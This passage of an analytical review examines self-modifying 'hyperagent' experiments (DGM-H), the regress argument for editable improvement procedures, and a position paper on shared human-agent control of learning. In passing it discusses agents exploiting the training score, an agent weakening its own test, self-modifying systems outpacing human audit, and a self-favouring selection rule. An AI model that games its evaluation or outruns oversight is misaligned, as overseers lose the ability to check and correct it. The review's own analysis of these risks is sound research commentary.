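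A further experiment tested whether the inherited improvements would keep accumulating by letting the modifying agents continue to edit themselves for 200 iterations. Those that started from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from the original program, but the difference was not significant. The transferred hyperagents improved faster at first but had lost most of their lead by the end. These results don't establish that the improvements compound, which requires each round to make the next more productive.

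DGM-H also improved ProofAutoGrader, a grader that already worked. Starting from this grader and a transferred modifying agent, it found a version that scored 0.700 on the test set and raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new version identified many more of the partly correct and almost correct solutions but fewer of the fully correct ones. This example does not have the format problem, and the gain is much smaller.

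### The regress argument

Zhang and colleagues use the regress argument to justify making the modifying agent editable. They reason that a fixed controller limits improvement, as does any fixed controller added above it, so a system must be able to edit its own improvement procedure.

In the main comparison, the fixed modifying agent could write any Python code into the task agent, so in principle it could produce almost any task agent. It failed because it rarely found useful changes within 100 iterations.

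The experiments therefore support the argument as a claim about how fast agents improve. How much a fixed controller slows improvement depends on the controller. A one-sentence instruction worked badly, while instructions people wrote for the tasks came close to DGM-H's performance. A fixed procedure can still hold back improvement when the tasks change, as the original DGM's did outside coding.

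The conclusion has a more serious problem, because DGM-H has a fixed top level too. The hyperagent can edit its prompts, tools, memory and control flow, but these parts stay outside its reach:

- the weights of the language models
- the tasks and their data
- the evaluation
- the number of iterations and the time limit for each
- in the main experiments, the rule that selects parents

By the same argument, this fixed outer process must also set a limit. Zhang and colleagues accept that every real system has some fixed boundary and claim only to have moved it outward. That claim is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that self-reference ends the regress, because DGM-H merges only the bottom two levels and people still design the level above them.

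Researchers also have good reasons to keep the evaluation outside the agent's control. An agent that could change its own test might weaken it, and researchers could no longer compare the agent's versions. DGM-H's agents have no access to the final test tasks, so they cannot copy the answers. They could still exploit weaknesses in the training score, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

Progress in their experiments levelled off within a few hundred iterations. They suggest the fixed tasks and evaluation may be responsible. The frozen language model may also be responsible, since it proposes every change and does the work in every new agent. The experiments don't separate these explanations, so it's unclear which fixed part would be most worth changing next.

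### Liu and van der Schaar's case for shared control

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in the position paper *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on a regress. They use "metacognitive" for the process that monitors and directs learning, which includes knowing the agent's abilities, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating how well the learning has gone. They call this process extrinsic when people write a fixed procedure for it, and intrinsic when the agent makes the decisions as it learns.

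They expect extrinsic procedures to fail in two situations. The first is when the tasks change. For example, training a model on reasoning that led to correct answers works for mathematics problems, but it needs a reliable way to tell which answers are correct, which many other tasks lack. The second is when the agent's abilities change. If an agent gets better at producing answers faster than it gets better at checking them, a loop that relies on the agent's checking becomes less effective.

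The mathematics-grading experiment tests the first of these situations fairly directly. Liu and van der Schaar suggested measuring metacognitive ability by how efficiently an agent learns an unfamiliar task. The transferred modifying agents did well on this kind of test, while those from the hand-customised DGM did not. No experiment in *Hyperagents* tests the second situation, which would require changing the agent's underlying ability while keeping the improvement procedure fixed.

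Liu and van der Schaar's evidence comes mainly from three case studies. One is Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, chooses its next challenges and saves new skills as executable code. It did better than agents following a curriculum designed by experts. But its method of acquiring skills stayed fixed, so its success supports letting an agent choose what to learn more than letting it change how it learns. Liu and van der Schaar call their observations preliminary, and the three systems do such different things that comparing them can't isolate the effect of intrinsic control.

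They propose several ways for people and the agent to share control. An agent that sets all its own goals could get stuck in unproductive learning or drift away from what people want, while constant human direction would be too slow. For example, people could set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning, or hand over more decisions as the agent proves reliable. DGM-H is close to the first arrangement, since people choose the tasks and evaluation and the agent chooses its method.

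Liu and van der Schaar also want oversight to develop alongside the agent. They recommend limits on unsafe behaviour, tools that let people understand the agent's decisions about learning, and sandboxes for trial and error until better monitoring exists. DGM-H runs in a sandbox and keeps full logs, but Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems may eventually change faster than people can audit them.

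### Letting the agents choose the parents

In one set of preliminary runs, Zhang and colleagues moved the boundary further by making parent selection editable. Their usual rule, designed by hand, gives agent $i$ a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(s_i - \bar s)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of the three highest scores and $n_i$ is the number of working children the agent already has. The chance of selection is proportional to this weight. For example, take an archive of three agents with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 that have 9, 1 and 0 children. Their chances are about 12%, 42% and 45%, so the weakest agent is the most likely parent because the search hasn't yet tried building on it.

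The editable version began by choosing parents at random. From then on, the newest agent in the archive supplied the selection rule, which later agents could rewrite. The table gives test scores averaged over paper review and robot reward design. Each score is the median of five runs, with the worst and best runs in brackets. The starting program scored 0.030.

| Parent selection | Average test score |
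|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Editable, starting from random | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Designed by hand | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the worst editable run did worse than every random one. The medians suggest that the agents can improve on random selection but haven't matched the human-designed rule.

The agents' rules were sensible, though. Within a few iterations of every run, the agents had written versions of a standard method called upper confidence bounds, which adds a bonus to the scores of options that the search has tried less often. Later versions added bonuses for diversity or recent agents, and some increased exploration when progress stalled. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the growing complexity made these rules too sensitive. The language model had probably seen upper confidence bounds in training,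 since the method is well known, so its reappearance is better evidence of useful recall than of discovery.

Letting agents edit the selection rule also creates a risk that the main experiments avoid. A faulty rule affects the whole archive until another agent replaces the rule, whereas a harmful change to a task agent affects only that agent and its descendants. A rule that favoured agents containing its own code could spread without raising any agent's score. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a case, and the fixed evaluation would still reveal the low scores.

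Other researchers have started to let parts of the evaluation change. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent evolves alongside the coding agent. The reviewer provides an early signal on each Polyglot task before the full benchmark evaluation. A reviewer that became too lenient could misdirect the search for a while, but researchers could detect the error from the benchmark results.
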